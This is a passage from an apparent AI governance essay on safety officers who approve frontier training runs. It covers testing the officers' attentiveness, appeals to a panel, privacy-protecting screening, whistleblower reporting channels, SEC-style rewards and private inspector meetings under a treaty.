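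A delay is harder for a company to accept when its competitors can move ahead, but a legal requirement would apply to all of them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. That suggests some support within the industry for common rules, though not necessarily for this one.

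If officers approve declarations out of habit, the rule could become useless without anyone noticing. To keep officers alert, the regulator could occasionally submit a false declaration, with the developer's help, and record whether the officer caught it. These tests would measure attention but not honesty, because a corrupt officer would also have good reason to catch the false declarations.

Officers could also be too strict, because they would get no reward for approving a harmless run but would be blamed for approving a disastrous one. Developers would therefore need a right of appeal. Sending the request to another officer would give a wrongdoer a second chance. If 5% of officers were corrupt and a developer could try two of them, its chance of getting a corrupt one would rise from 5% to almost 10%. An appeal should instead go to a panel that sees the first officer's reasons and can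 approve the run only by majority vote.

Screening would intrude on the officers' privacy. If it resembled the PRP, they would have to give access to their medical, credit and police records and answer questions about their lives outside work. A developer that held this information could use it to pressure officers who had debts or an illness they wanted to hide. The outside employer should keep the records and tell the developer only whether an officer is cleared. Screening only the officers would involve far fewer people than screening every engineer on a large run.

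The rule must also specify whom the officer may tell. The officer needs to be able to report outside the company, because internal reports would be useless against its leadership, but unrestricted disclosure might expose the developer's legitimate secrets to competitors or foreign spies. A reasonable minimum would let the officer report directly to the regulator, go to a second authority if the regulator ignored the report, and consult a lawyer whom the developer did not pay.

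Financial rewards could make reporting more attractive. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. An officer whose job was to report violations might deserve a smaller reward than an engineer who took a personal risk. Large rewards could also encourage false accusations.

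A right to report does not help someone who cannot reach the person they are supposed to tell. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined violator might physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting a verifying authority, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors could meet each officer privately every month. A frightened officer might still lie, but a missed meeting would give the inspectors a reason to visit the data center.
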